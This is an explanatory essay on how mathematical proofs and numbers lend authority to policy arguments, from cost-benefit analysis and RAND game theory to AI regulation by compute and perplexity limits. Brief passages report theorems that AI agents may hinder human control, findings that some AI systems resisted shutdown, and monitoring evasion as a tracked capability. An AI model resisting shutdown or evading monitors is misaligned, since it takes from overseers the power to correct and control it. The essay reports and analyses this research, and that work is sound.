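# Mathematical formalism as a source of authority in policy arguments, from cost-benefit analysis and RAND to AI risk

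## What a proof can and cannot add to a policy argument

Mathematical formalism is the use of defined symbols, axioms, equations and proofs to state claims and derive others from them. Engineers and economists brought it into public policy when they began to justify dams and roads by adding up costs and benefits. After the Second World War, analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the US Air Force, applied game theory to nuclear strategy. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence have now proved theorems too, which people cite both to warn of disaster and to reassure. Anyone with the training can check a formal argument line by line, which is hard to do with a verbal one. Officials and funders may also draw stronger conclusions from a formal argument than its evidence supports.

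In May 2024, 75 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which governments had requested at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. In its discussion of loss of control, the report says that some "mathematical findings" suggest future AI agents may use "strategies that hinder human control", but adds in the same sentence that it is unclear how well the findings would apply to real systems.

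The warning would have the same content without the word "mathematical". The word indicates that somebody wrote down assumptions about an artificial agent precisely enough to derive its behaviour from them, so a reader who accepts the assumptions must also accept the conclusion about behaviour. It is not evidence that the agents companies build will fit those assumptions, though a hurried minister could easily read it that way.

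### From axioms to a recommendation

An axiom is a statement that a mathematician takes as given. A theorem is a statement that follows from the axioms, and a proof is the chain of steps from the axioms to the theorem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* reproduces a toy example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, with five axioms about points and lines: there is at least one line; two lines have at most one point in common; any two points lie together on exactly one line; every line has at least two points; and the number of points is finite. If we add a sixth axiom, that every line has exactly three points, we can prove the theorem that the number of points is odd. If we pick any point, every other point shares exactly one line with it, and each line through it holds exactly two others. The other points therefore fall into pairs, so their number is even,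 and adding the first point makes the total odd.

The proof does not depend on what points and lines are. If "point" means a member of staff and "line" means a committee, the theorem describes a ministry in which every committee has three members and any two people sit together on exactly one committee. An adviser could truthfully tell the minister that mathematics rules out a staff of twelve under this scheme. But the adviser still has to find out whether the minister's own staff sit on committees in that way. If two of them share a second committee, the theorem is still true but does not apply to the ministry.

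Logicians call anything that satisfies a set of axioms a model of those axioms, so a ministry of that kind would be a model in their sense. In policy arguments, as in science, "model" usually means a simplified description of something, such as a ministry, an economy or an AI agent.

The claim that the minister's staff fit the axioms is a bridge premise, meaning a claim that the objects in a theorem correspond to particular things in the world. The proof does not supply this premise. Albert Einstein (1921) gave a classic account of one in *Geometry and Experience*, a lecture to the Prussian Academy of Sciences. He explained that for modern mathematicians, "point" and "straight line" have no content beyond what the axioms state. Geometry begins to concern real objects when somebody adds the proposition that solid bodies can take up positions relative to one another as bodies do in Euclid's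 three-dimensional geometry. It then becomes a branch of physics, and measurement can show it to be wrong. Without that proposition, no measurement can refute the theorems, but in Einstein's words, "as far as they are certain, they do not refer to reality".

Einstein's own work had cast doubt on the bridge premise that solid objects obey Euclid's rules, though not on Euclid's theorems. He pointed out that in a rotating frame of reference, moving bodies contract, so solid objects stop obeying those rules.

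Einstein also answered the objection that geometry can never apply because no body is perfectly rigid. A physicist can determine the state of a measuring rod accurately enough for it to stand in for a rigid one. Similarly, a bridge premise need not be exactly true, but somebody has to know how far off it is. The mathematician Henri Poincaré had raised a harder objection. He argued that experience tests geometry only together with the rest of physics, so anyone who wishes to keep Euclid can do so by changing physical laws elsewhere. Einstein granted that Poincaré was right in principle. People can protect a policy argument in the same way. When an AI system fails to behave as a theorem would suggest, a defender can keep the bridge premise by replying that the system was not yet capable enough.

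Philosophers of science have used other names for the premise that connects a formal result to the world. Patrick Suppes's *What is a scientific theory* describes the standard sketch of a theory, in which "co-ordinating definitions" give an abstract calculus its empirical content. "Premise" is the better word for policy, because a claim about AI agents can be false.

An argument from a theorem to a policy has four parts: assumptions, a theorem, an interpretation and a recommendation. The table compares the committee case with the argument about AI agents.

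| Step | Committees | AI agents | What supports the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Any two people share exactly one committee, and each committee has three members | An idealised agent plans well and pursues a randomly chosen goal | The modeller's choice |
| Theorem | The number of people is odd | Many such agents would hinder attempts to interfere with their goals | Proof |
| Interpretation | This ministry cannot have twelve staff | Agents that companies build may hinder human control | A bridge premise |
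| Recommendation | Hire a thirteenth person | Require safeguards before release | Values, costs and the alternatives |

A proof shows only that a theorem follows from its assumptions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher R. I. G. Hughes divided scientific modelling into three steps: scientists let a model stand for something (denotation), derive results within the model (demonstration), and apply those results to the thing it stands for (interpretation). Mathematics provides certainty only in the demonstration step.

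Bengio and colleagues identified the weak link in the AI case. They wrote that most of the research assumes a randomly chosen goal, whereas developers can do a good deal to influence which goals a system acquires. More proofs from the same assumption would not help, but observation might. Scientists advising the United Nations have since found that some AI systems had resisted human attempts to shut them down, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw. This supports the interpretation without relying on a theorem, but it leaves open whether the systems resisted for the reason the theorems would give.

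A policy recommendation needs support beyond the proof. Bengio's group made no recommendation and left the choice of policy to policymakers. Even in the ministry example, moving from the proof to a recommendation takes some care. An official who remembers only that the number of people must be odd may dismiss one person, leaving eleven. The scheme would fail again because eleven people make 55 pairs, each committee includes three pairs, and 55 is not divisible by three. Thirteen people would work but add another salary, and the minister may prefer to scrap the rule about committees.

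### Deserved and persuasive authority

Persuasive authority is the power of a form of argument to win assent, whether or not the argument deserves it. A proof deserves a good deal of assent. As Einstein remarked, people who agree on the axioms and the rules of deduction will reach the same conclusions. A theorem also states its assumptions, so critics can see what to dispute. Bengio's group could object to the assumption of a randomly chosen goal because the mathematicians had to write it down. A verbal warning about AI agents might have rested on the same assumption for years without anyone noticing.

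A proof lends undeserved authority to a policy argument when readers extend their confidence in the proof to the rest of the argument. Paul Pfleiderer's *Chameleons* (2020) describes how this happens in finance and economics. A theorist, Q, builds a model on assumptions that are doubtful but not absurd, and colleagues begin to cite it as "Q shows that X", which is short for "Q shows that X follows from certain assumptions". Over time, some readers take X for a plausible statement about the economy. If a sceptic challenges the assumptions, defenders reply that all models have unrealistic ones. If the sceptic asks for evidence, they reply that nobody has yet refuted X. Misplaced appeals to mathematical elegance also help keep such models in use, according to Pfleiderer. In Pfleiderer's view, a logically correct model belongs on the bookshelf, but anyone who wants to apply it should first check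 it against what people already know about the world.

A reply, *Chameleon models in economics*, argues for testing models rigorously wherever possible rather than rejecting them in advance for their assumptions. That is good advice for a model of inflation, which can be checked against new figures as they arrive. It helps less with a disaster that could happen only once, because the decisive test would come too late to inform the decision. In *Escape from model-land*, Thompson and Smith (2019) advised modellers of all kinds that decisions are more robust when they rest on estimates of real-world quantities, with the uncertainty stated openly, than when they rest on what is optimal inside the model.

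### Utility and expected utility

Many of the theorems in disputes about AI risk concern agents that maximise expected utility, and some funders compare projects by a similar calculation. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent prefers. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent chooses that act:

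EU(act) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome, given the act) × U(outcome)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Getting wet has utility 0, staying dry while carrying an umbrella has 5, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it gives an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but taking the umbrella gives 4 and leaving it gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it.

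The spacing between the utilities changed. Carrying the umbrella was originally halfway between the worst outcome and the best, but with the new numbers it is only a third of the way up. Because the chance of a dry walk without the umbrella is 40%, taking it is worthwhile only if it is more than 40% of the way up, so the new numbers reverse the recommendation. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, would make no difference. Whoever chooses the numbers, not the formula, decides how bad it is to get wet, and in public policy that may be the person whose recommendation depends on them.

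Expected utility is the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, according to the encyclopedia's companion entry on its rivals (2022). Critics point to infinite values, goods that can't be compared on one scale, probabilities too vague for a single number, and people who dislike risk without being irrational. Defenders answer partly with coherence theorems, which they take to show that an agent who departs from the theory is open to sure losses.

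### The chance that the argument is flawed

Probabilities need as much care as utilities. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster has calculated it on the condition that the argument is sound. Write X for the disaster and A for "the argument is sound". The expert supplies P(X|A), the probability of X given A. A government wants P(X), and the axioms of probability connect the two:

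P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose an argument gives a disaster a one in a billion chance of happening. Suppose also that the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if the argument is flawed, the disaster has a one in 100 chance. The case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion to the disaster's probability, and the case where it is flawed adds 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000. The total is about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the argument's original figure. If the disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the number Ord and colleagues used for the destruction of the Earth, the expected deaths rise from 6.5 to about 65,000.

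In their own example, Ord and colleagues set both unknowns at one in 1,000, which gives a total of about one in a million. They admitted that nobody has much idea what value to use for P(X|not A). They had some evidence for the chance of a flaw, and one in 1,000 may be too low. They cited a statistical estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and a paper can contain a serious mistake without being retracted.

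They also broke soundness into three parts: an adequate background theory, an adequate model, and correct calculations. A proof can show that the calculations are correct. That would have done little to help the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the theory, but their model left out the decay of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

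Reassuring arguments have the same problem. The safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory, drew on an analysis that took around 30 steps to put the chance of producing a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.3%, far above the risk the physicists had calculated. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. The physicists had reasoned partly from the fact that the Earth and other bodies had survived natural collisions, but if such collisions did destroy planets, only observers on surviving planets could reason about the risk. Tegmark and Bostrom's repaired estimate was below one in a trillion per year, so the reassuring conclusion held even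 though the original argument for it was flawed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to law, arguing that the upper bound on the risk from CERN's Large Hadron Collider is set mostly by the chance that its safety assessment is flawed.

Ord and colleagues argued that practically any correction to a figure of one in a billion raises it, because there is hardly any room for a lower one. They were responding to the objection that a flaw could just as well mean that the disaster is less likely than the expert thought. They also applied their method to their own argument. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and governments should take the one in a billion at face value, the remaining 10% chance that their revised figure of one in a million is right still raises the estimate to about one in ten million.

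When the argument is for a very high probability, the correction goes down, and that is where proofs of danger belong. Take a valid proof that AI systems of some kind will escape control. If its premises hold, the bridge premise among them, the outcome is certain, so P(X|A) = 1. Suppose that the premises have a 30% chance of holding, and that the risk is 10% if they do not. Then

P(X) = 1 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.37

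The proof doesn't change the 30% probability that the premises are true, or the 10% probability of loss of control if they are false. It changes only the probability of loss of control if the premises are true, which it raises to 100%. If an official had put that probability at 50% before reading the proof, her overall estimate was 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 22%, and the proof raises it by 15 points to 37%. If she had given the premises only a 2% chance of being true, the proof would have raised her estimate by one point, from about 11% to about 12%. A sceptic who refutes the premises lowers the estimate only to 10%, because the failure of one argument for a danger is not evidence of safety.

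The 30% probability for the premises has to come from outside the proof. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) says that in risk management, probabilities are often imprecise and contested, that they usually come from experts' qualitative judgements, and that people who cannot avoid a choice have nothing better to work with. Two officials could accept the same proof and agree that its conclusion has a 10% chance of being true if any premise is false. If one gives the premises a 10% probability and the other gives them 60%, they will put the probability of the conclusion at 19% and 64%.

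## Why officials turn to numbers when they are not trusted

An official who gives a premise a 60% chance of being true has to defend that figure as her own judgement. If a court or a rival department suspects her of bias, she is safer with a figure that any clerk would reach by following published steps. The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that quantification spreads through government mainly because officials are weak and exposed to suspicion, and much less because numbers had succeeded in physics.

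### Rules in place of trusted people

Porter uses the term "mechanical objectivity" for deciding by fixed public rules that leave little room for personal judgement. "Objective" here means "not subjective" rather than "true", so a rule that gives the same answer whoever applies it is objective even if the answer is bad. An expert using her judgement may do better, but outsiders have to trust her.

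Porter's *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996) uses income tax as its example. A government could ask people to contribute their fair share, but they would dwell on their hardships. It could appoint wise accountants to tell each person what to pay, and they might do better than the tax code. But their decisions would vary from town to town, and people would soon suspect favouritism. So governments write detailed rules. Tax advisers then look for loopholes, the authorities close them with more rules, and the code grows.

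Auditors often know things about a company that its figures conceal. In the 1920s and 1930s, leading American accountants argued that standard figures mislead and that investors would do better to rely on an accountant's professional opinion. They lost the argument because regulators feared that investors would lose confidence in accounts without uniform categories. The profession set up its own standards board to stop the Securities and Exchange Commission from dictating all the rules. Porter took this as a sign of weakness, because he defined an elite as people entitled to use discretion in matters of public interest, and American accountants had largely lost that right.

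British actuaries and accountants had won much the same argument in the Victorian period. After a series of insurance scandals, Parliament considered making insurers report by a standard method. The actuaries, who calculate how much an insurer needs to hold against future claims, replied that no fixed formula could show whether a company was sound, and that this took the skill of a man of experience and good character. The philosopher of science Jerome Ravetz writes in *In Numbers We Trust* (1997), his review of Porter's book for *Issues in Science and Technology*, that they also argued that too much openness would alarm the public needlessly. The actuaries got a system of private understandings between regulators and professionals.

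In Porter's French case, the state engineers who planned roads, bridges and railways had trained at the École Polytechnique and knew far more mathematics than most American dam builders. In 1844 one of them, Jules Dupuit, published a method for measuring the benefits of a bridge. According to Porter, Dupuit's colleagues used such calculations to inform their judgement but seldom let a formula decide, because their standing was secure enough that few people could make them show their working. Bradford and Feiveson say in *Benefits and Costs, Winners and Losers* that the method developed relatively little until the US government adopted it in the 1930s. This gap of some ninety years supports Porter's argument, because able people had the mathematics all that time and it became a binding rule only in a country where officials were under attack.

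France, Britain and the United States differ in many ways besides how much people trust officials, so comparing them can't settle whether distrust leads officials to rely on numbers. The two groups of accountants are more alike, since they did similar work. But the American regulators were acting after the crash of 1929, which might have led to strict rules in any country. Porter could answer that the crash had this effect because it destroyed trust.

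### How the Corps of Engineers lost its discretion

The US Army Corps of Engineers built levees, harbours and dams. Members of the congressional committees that oversaw it wanted projects for their own districts and rarely asked how the Corps had arrived at its figures. A flood control act of 1936 required the Corps to find that a project's benefits exceeded its costs before Congress could authorise it, and similar rules for navigation and irrigation followed within a few years. According to Porter, the laws did not abruptly change how the Corps worked. But they came with a huge increase in spending on water, which gave more people a reason to object.

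Electricity companies saw public dams as creeping socialism. They told Congress that the Army Corps of Engineers had exaggerated the value of the electricity from its dams by ignoring how demand varies over the day. Railways, which stood to lose freight to canals, made the Corps explain how it had sampled shippers, forecast traffic and chosen its interest rates. The companies and railways won few of these disputes, but afterwards the Corps found it much harder to defend a figure by appealing to its own expert judgement.

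The Corps's fiercest opponent was another federal agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams in the western states. Both agencies wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the project was to go to the agency whose kind of benefit was larger, irrigation for the Bureau or flood control for the Corps. The directive made the dispute worse because the agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps and President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, while large and small farmers used the rival figures for their own ends. By 1940 the process was out of control, and open fighting continued for more than a decade.

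Officials concluded that only uniform methods could prevent another such quarrel. The Bureau of the Budget supervised their drafting, and the agencies increasingly recruited academic economists to apply them. Economists therefore arrived after the quarrel and gave a theoretical basis to a method that engineers had improvised under pressure. Porter described their influence as "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence", meaning that politicians let economists take part in decisions because they believed the rules left economists no choice.

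### A dam that passed at one interest rate and failed at another

The rules left plenty to argue over. Bradford and Feiveson worked through the Corps's case for a dam at Tocks Island on the Delaware River, which would have cost about $400 million to build. Its benefits would have arrived over a century, so the Corps had to convert the building cost into an equal annual charge. If C is the cost, r the discount rate (the rate at which a dollar loses value by arriving a year later) and N the number of years, the annual charge is

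A = C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−N)

Spread over 100 years, a $400 million cost comes to $13.1 million a year at a rate of 3⅛% and $40 million a year at 10%. The other costs came to about $5 million a year and the benefits to $29 million. Bradford and Feiveson held both constant to isolate the effect of the rate.

| Discount rate | Annual costs ($ million) | Benefits divided by costs |
|---|---|---|
| 3⅛% | 18.3 | 1.6 |
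| 5⅝% | 27.5 | 1.1 |
| 6⅞% | 32.7 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 45.2 | 0.6 |

A benefit-cost ratio below one ruled a project out, and the ratio depended on the discount rate. Congress had fixed the rate at 3⅛% for projects of the early 1960s and let them keep it. In 1973 the federal council that wrote the guidelines chose 6⅞% for new projects, a rate at which the Tocks Island dam would have failed. Congress then lowered it to 5⅝%, at which the dam would have narrowly passed. Both sides knew that the rate could decide whether a dam was built. Conservationists usually care a great deal about the distant future, but they argued for high discount rates, which give it hardly any weight, because high rates made dams less likely to pass.

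The Corps had no say in the rate. In that respect the rules took discretion away from an agency that Congress did not trust, as Porter describes. But that discretion passed to the people who wrote the guidelines. They also set the value of a day's swimming or hiking at $1.35, and recreation was the largest benefit in the calculation. Congress kept a good deal of freedom too, since it used the ratio as a coarse filter, seldom asked how it was calculated, and chose as it liked among the projects that passed.

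The Corps did not publish the assumptions behind its Tocks Island figures until 1974, so outsiders could read the benefit-cost ratio but not reproduce it. Once Bradford and Feiveson could reproduce it, they also saw what it left out. The Corps counted $93.5 million for land and damages, mostly the price of buying private property. One resident, whose parents had to move, said that their spring house had never run dry and "was worth a million dollars".

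### Physicists and personal trust

Porter's last chapter suggests that officials did not learn to quantify by imitating physics, because it finds stricter rules in other fields. In Ravetz's summary, high-energy physicists decide which results to believe largely by who produced them and how good that person's work is, and only secondarily by refereed publication. Porter found the insistence on explicit rules of inference in fields with less prestige or more exposure to politics. The American psychologists' publication manual, for example, once advised researchers to treat a test of statistical significance like a tax return, taking what was due to them and no more.

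This contrast is a little too simple. Ravetz pointed out that leading physicists can rely on personal knowledge because lower-status staff do highly disciplined technical work underneath them. Particle physicists also follow a strict public convention of not announcing a discovery until the signal reaches five standard deviations, a level that chance alone would produce about once in 3.5 million tries. However, their experiments now involve thousands of people, too many to know one another, and Porter's theory would predict such a rule in a group of that size.

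Ravetz accepted most of Porter's history. He thought modern trust in numbers was better founded than the old trust in astrology, but it disturbed him that people sometimes believe a figure merely because it is a figure. He wrote that when analysts hide how uncertain their inputs are, the output is meaningless, and gave as an example the calculations used to support the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme of the 1980s. Porter held that cost-benefit analysis is credible because people believe that rules dictate the result, so evidence of creative judgement is damning. But Ravetz observed that in environmental risk assessment everybody knows that values and assumptions shape the figures, and that specialists have strengthened the field by admitting this. Apparently, people can still trust numbers after learning that analysts made choices in producing them, provided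 the analysts disclose those choices.

Distrust is not always bad. The railways were self-interested, but they got the Corps to explain itself. Closed, informal regulation in Britain had its own failures. Ravetz blamed official complacency for much of the "mad cow" epidemic, in which the government had not even kept a database of affected herds.

### Counting operations

Legislators who wanted to regulate the most capable AI models faced a similar problem. They did not want to take a company's word for what its model could do, and few agencies had staff who could find out. They settled on the amount of computation used in training as the measure. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets the threshold at 10^26.

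A common approximation for the number of operations is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of tokens (the words and word fragments it trains on). A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10^25 operations. European regulators would presume it risky, but the Californian law would not cover it.

A developer can calculate this figure before training begins, and an outsider can check it roughly against chips and electricity bills. Using it to judge danger requires a bridge premise, that more computation means a more dangerous model, and this premise weakens as developers learn to get more out of each operation. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that had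 advanced the frontier. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported the disclosure in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A threshold of 10^26 misses those models. The European law has some protection against this because legislators put back some expert judgement. The European Commission can designate a model that falls below the law's threshold, and a company can contest the presumption if its model falls above it.

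### Perplexity as a public number

OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, has proposed a different number. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for perplexity as a measure that developers could share. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) treats a language model as, at bottom, a predictor of text, and perplexity is a score of how well it predicts. For a text of N tokens,

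log-perplexity = −(1/N) × sum over tokens of ln P(token, given the text before it)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of ln 2, or about 0.69, and a perplexity of 2, equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower values of both measures are better. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss when they measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

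Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" once models reach a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but did not know what they would be. He proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a definite milestone. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ".

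OpenAI's published scores give some reason to watch perplexity. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) studied 13 OpenAI models for the evaluation group METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A METR staff member, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, thought perplexity was a much better guide than computation alone because so much recent progress has come from using computation more efficiently.

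Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but found three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. One is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which developers reward a model for solving problems and behaving well. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese site 凤凰网科技, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. OpenAI's own graph supports his point. Don't Worry About the Vase observed that it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

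Kaplan's second objection was that developers could easily make the number worse without making the model worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, remarked that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose that one token in 200 contains a Z and that the model gives each of those tokens a probability of e^−20, about one in 500 million. Each one adds 20 to the sum that is averaged to give log-perplexity, so log-perplexity rises by about 0.1. OpenAI would have needed about four and a half years to lower its log-perplexity by that much at the slow pace that Cotra and colleagues measured from 2022 to early 2026. An auditor who looked at the score token by token would catch this crude trick, but the developer would move on to a subtler one, much as Porter's tax advisers do.

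The third objection was that a limit only on pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considered more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

The two scientists disagreed less than this suggests. Larsen and colleagues listed four problems that Pachocki had himself acknowledged, including the difficulty of comparing laboratories and the failure to count advances outside pretraining. He had also asked for limits based on "other measurements". Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, said he was eager to work on shared measures, and suggested tracking three things alongside loss: the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how far AI speeds up AI research.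 Larsen and colleagues judged a simple limit on perplexity to be good but weaker than other ways of slowing down, though harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, a company's own argument that its system is safe.

### Rivals with their own yardsticks

Much of this resembles the Kings River case. The AI companies do not trust one another to hold back, and OpenAI argued that cautious companies would fall behind without shared rules. It said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost". A company cannot verify that a rival is being careful, but a number looks like something it could check.

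Each company also has its own way of measuring. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90, a company that divides the passage into 130 tokens reports a loss of 0.69 per token, while one that divides it into 180 reports 0.50. Under a fixed limit per token, Anthropic would have to stop while OpenAI could continue with an equally good model. OpenAI staff immediately replied that they had made no specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. They were right that it was easy, since dividing by the number of characters would remove this particular distortion. Davidmanheim objected that a good-faith proposal would not have left others to explain why the rule needed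 adjusting.

In Porter's history, though, the rivals were subject to outside authority. The 1936 act bound the Corps, and the Bureau of the Budget could insist on common methods. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. OpenAI computes its scores on a sample of its own code, which outsiders cannot see, and Anthropic also uses its own data. For now, people can read the perplexity figures but not reproduce them, as was true of the Tocks Island ratio before 1974.

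The number would also settle only when developers should stop, not when they could start again. They could restart once people's ability to monitor AI had reached a milestone, and nobody has a formula for that. Somebody would have to judge whether the new monitoring methods were good enough, with billions of dollars at stake. If Porter is right, the pressure to replace that judgement with a rule will be strongest at that point, and so will the temptation to pick a rule that is easy to pass.

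A count of operations is easier for outsiders to check than perplexity, but it is a poorer guide to what a model can do. One commenter on Davidmanheim's post preferred caps on computation and considered perplexity easy to manipulate, while Davidmanheim thought perplexity was harder to manipulate than most of the plausible alternatives. Both agreed that a limit on pretraining alone would not be enough.

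### Whether the account covers theorems

Porter wrote about numbers and rules, and a theorem about AI agents gives an official neither. An official can compare a benefit-cost ratio with one, or the number of operations in a training run with 10^26. The theorems that Bengio's group described concern what many idealised agents would do, and an official cannot use them to calculate a result for a particular company's model. The European and Californian thresholds are set in operations, so no theorem can trigger them.

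Some of Porter's account does apply to proofs. A proof constrains its author much as a rule constrains a clerk, but the author can still choose the assumptions, just as the Tocks Island analysis left room to choose the discount rate. It also does not matter much that few officials could follow the proof. Porter observed that very few shareholders can read the audited accounts they receive, and that most people who rely on statistical tests do not understand the mathematics behind them. They rely on the idea that somebody competent, and preferably hostile, could have found a mistake, and so does an official who cites a theorem. The official ought to ask whether any such person has checked it, because a theorem about AI may have had only a few friendly readers, while the Corps had the railways going through its figures.

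Theorems also fit this explanation less well because mathematicians often accept a long proof when people they know and respect have checked it. In this respect, they are more like high-energy physicists than tax inspectors. An official who relies on their theorem is therefore trusting a small group of experts, the arrangement that mechanical objectivity was meant to replace. Suspicion may explain why she would welcome a theorem to cite, but not why she had heard of that particular theory. That depends more on who paid for it, as the Air Force paid for game theory at RAND.

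## How game theory gained its standing at RAND and returned in arguments about an AI race

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The mathematician John von Neumann proved its first important theorem in 1928, in a paper on parlour games. In 1944 he and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, and within a few years the Air Force was paying mathematicians at RAND to apply the theory to war. Unlike Porter's engineers, who had turned to numbers in response to distrust, RAND's mathematicians were greatly trusted before they had any results to show.

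### A raid on two targets

Suppose an attacker can bomb one of two targets, A or B, and the defender has enough guns to protect only one. The attacker gains 3 by hitting A when it is undefended, 1 by hitting B when it is undefended, and nothing at a defended target. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, which makes this a zero-sum game. A payoff table lists the attacker's gain for every combination of choices:

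| | Defender guards A | Defender guards B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0 | 3 |
| Attack B | 1 | 0 |

An attacker who always attacks A will soon find it defended, so it is better to be unpredictable. If the attacker chooses A with probability p, the average gain is 3p when the defender guards B and 1 − p when the defender guards A. A cautious attacker makes the smaller of these two figures as large as possible, which happens when 3p = 1 − p. The attacker should therefore attack A a quarter of the time, for an average gain of 0.75 whatever the defender does. The defender can prevent any larger average gain by guarding A three-quarters of the time, because an attack on either target then yields an average of 0.75.

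Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that every zero-sum game between two players with a finite number of choices has a value. One player can guarantee winning at least this amount on average, and the other can prevent them from averaging more.

Now suppose the analyst decides that A is worth 9 instead of 3. The two figures are equal when 9p = 1 − p, so the attacker should send one raid in ten to A instead of one in four, and the value of the game rises to 0.9. The attacker goes for the more valuable target less often because the defender now guards it nine times out of ten. The theorem is the same in both cases, and it cannot determine whether A is worth 3 or 9, or whether the enemy loses exactly what the attacker gains.

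*Games and Simulations* (Dalkey, 1964), a talk by a RAND researcher, explained why soldiers liked this kind of solution. The strategy was safe because an enemy's mistake could never hurt you, and you could announce it in advance without losing anything. The attacker in the example could publish the one-in-four rule, as long as nobody learned which target came next.

### Reputation, money and secrecy

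Von Neumann published his first mathematical paper at 17 and worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, according to The Nation's *The World John von Neumann Built*. He later chaired the weapons panel of the Air Force's scientific advisory board. Van Dongen (2014), in *The historical contingency of rationality*, describes President Eisenhower giving the terminally ill von Neumann a medal in 1956. Von Neumann said he hoped to live long enough to deserve it, and Eisenhower answered, "We need you." Some of this confidence in him extended to game theory. In 1949 a Pentagon analyst told the writer John McDonald that he hoped it would work "just as we hoped in 1942 that the atomic bomb would work".

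That remark appears in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (O'Neill, 1990), which also reports that von Neumann avoided game concepts when he thought about international affairs. People still credit him with conclusions he did not draw. In *Explaining the Long Peace*, Zagare (2018) accused one economist of attributing to von Neumann a view of the superpowers that had "no basis in fact".

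*The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (Hounshell, 1997) traces RAND to General Henry Arnold, who wanted to keep the wartime scientists working for the air force. RAND began in 1946 as a division of the Douglas Aircraft Company, under a contract that promised "independent objective analyses", and became a separate non-profit organisation in 1948. The Air Force remained its main source of funds until 1962.

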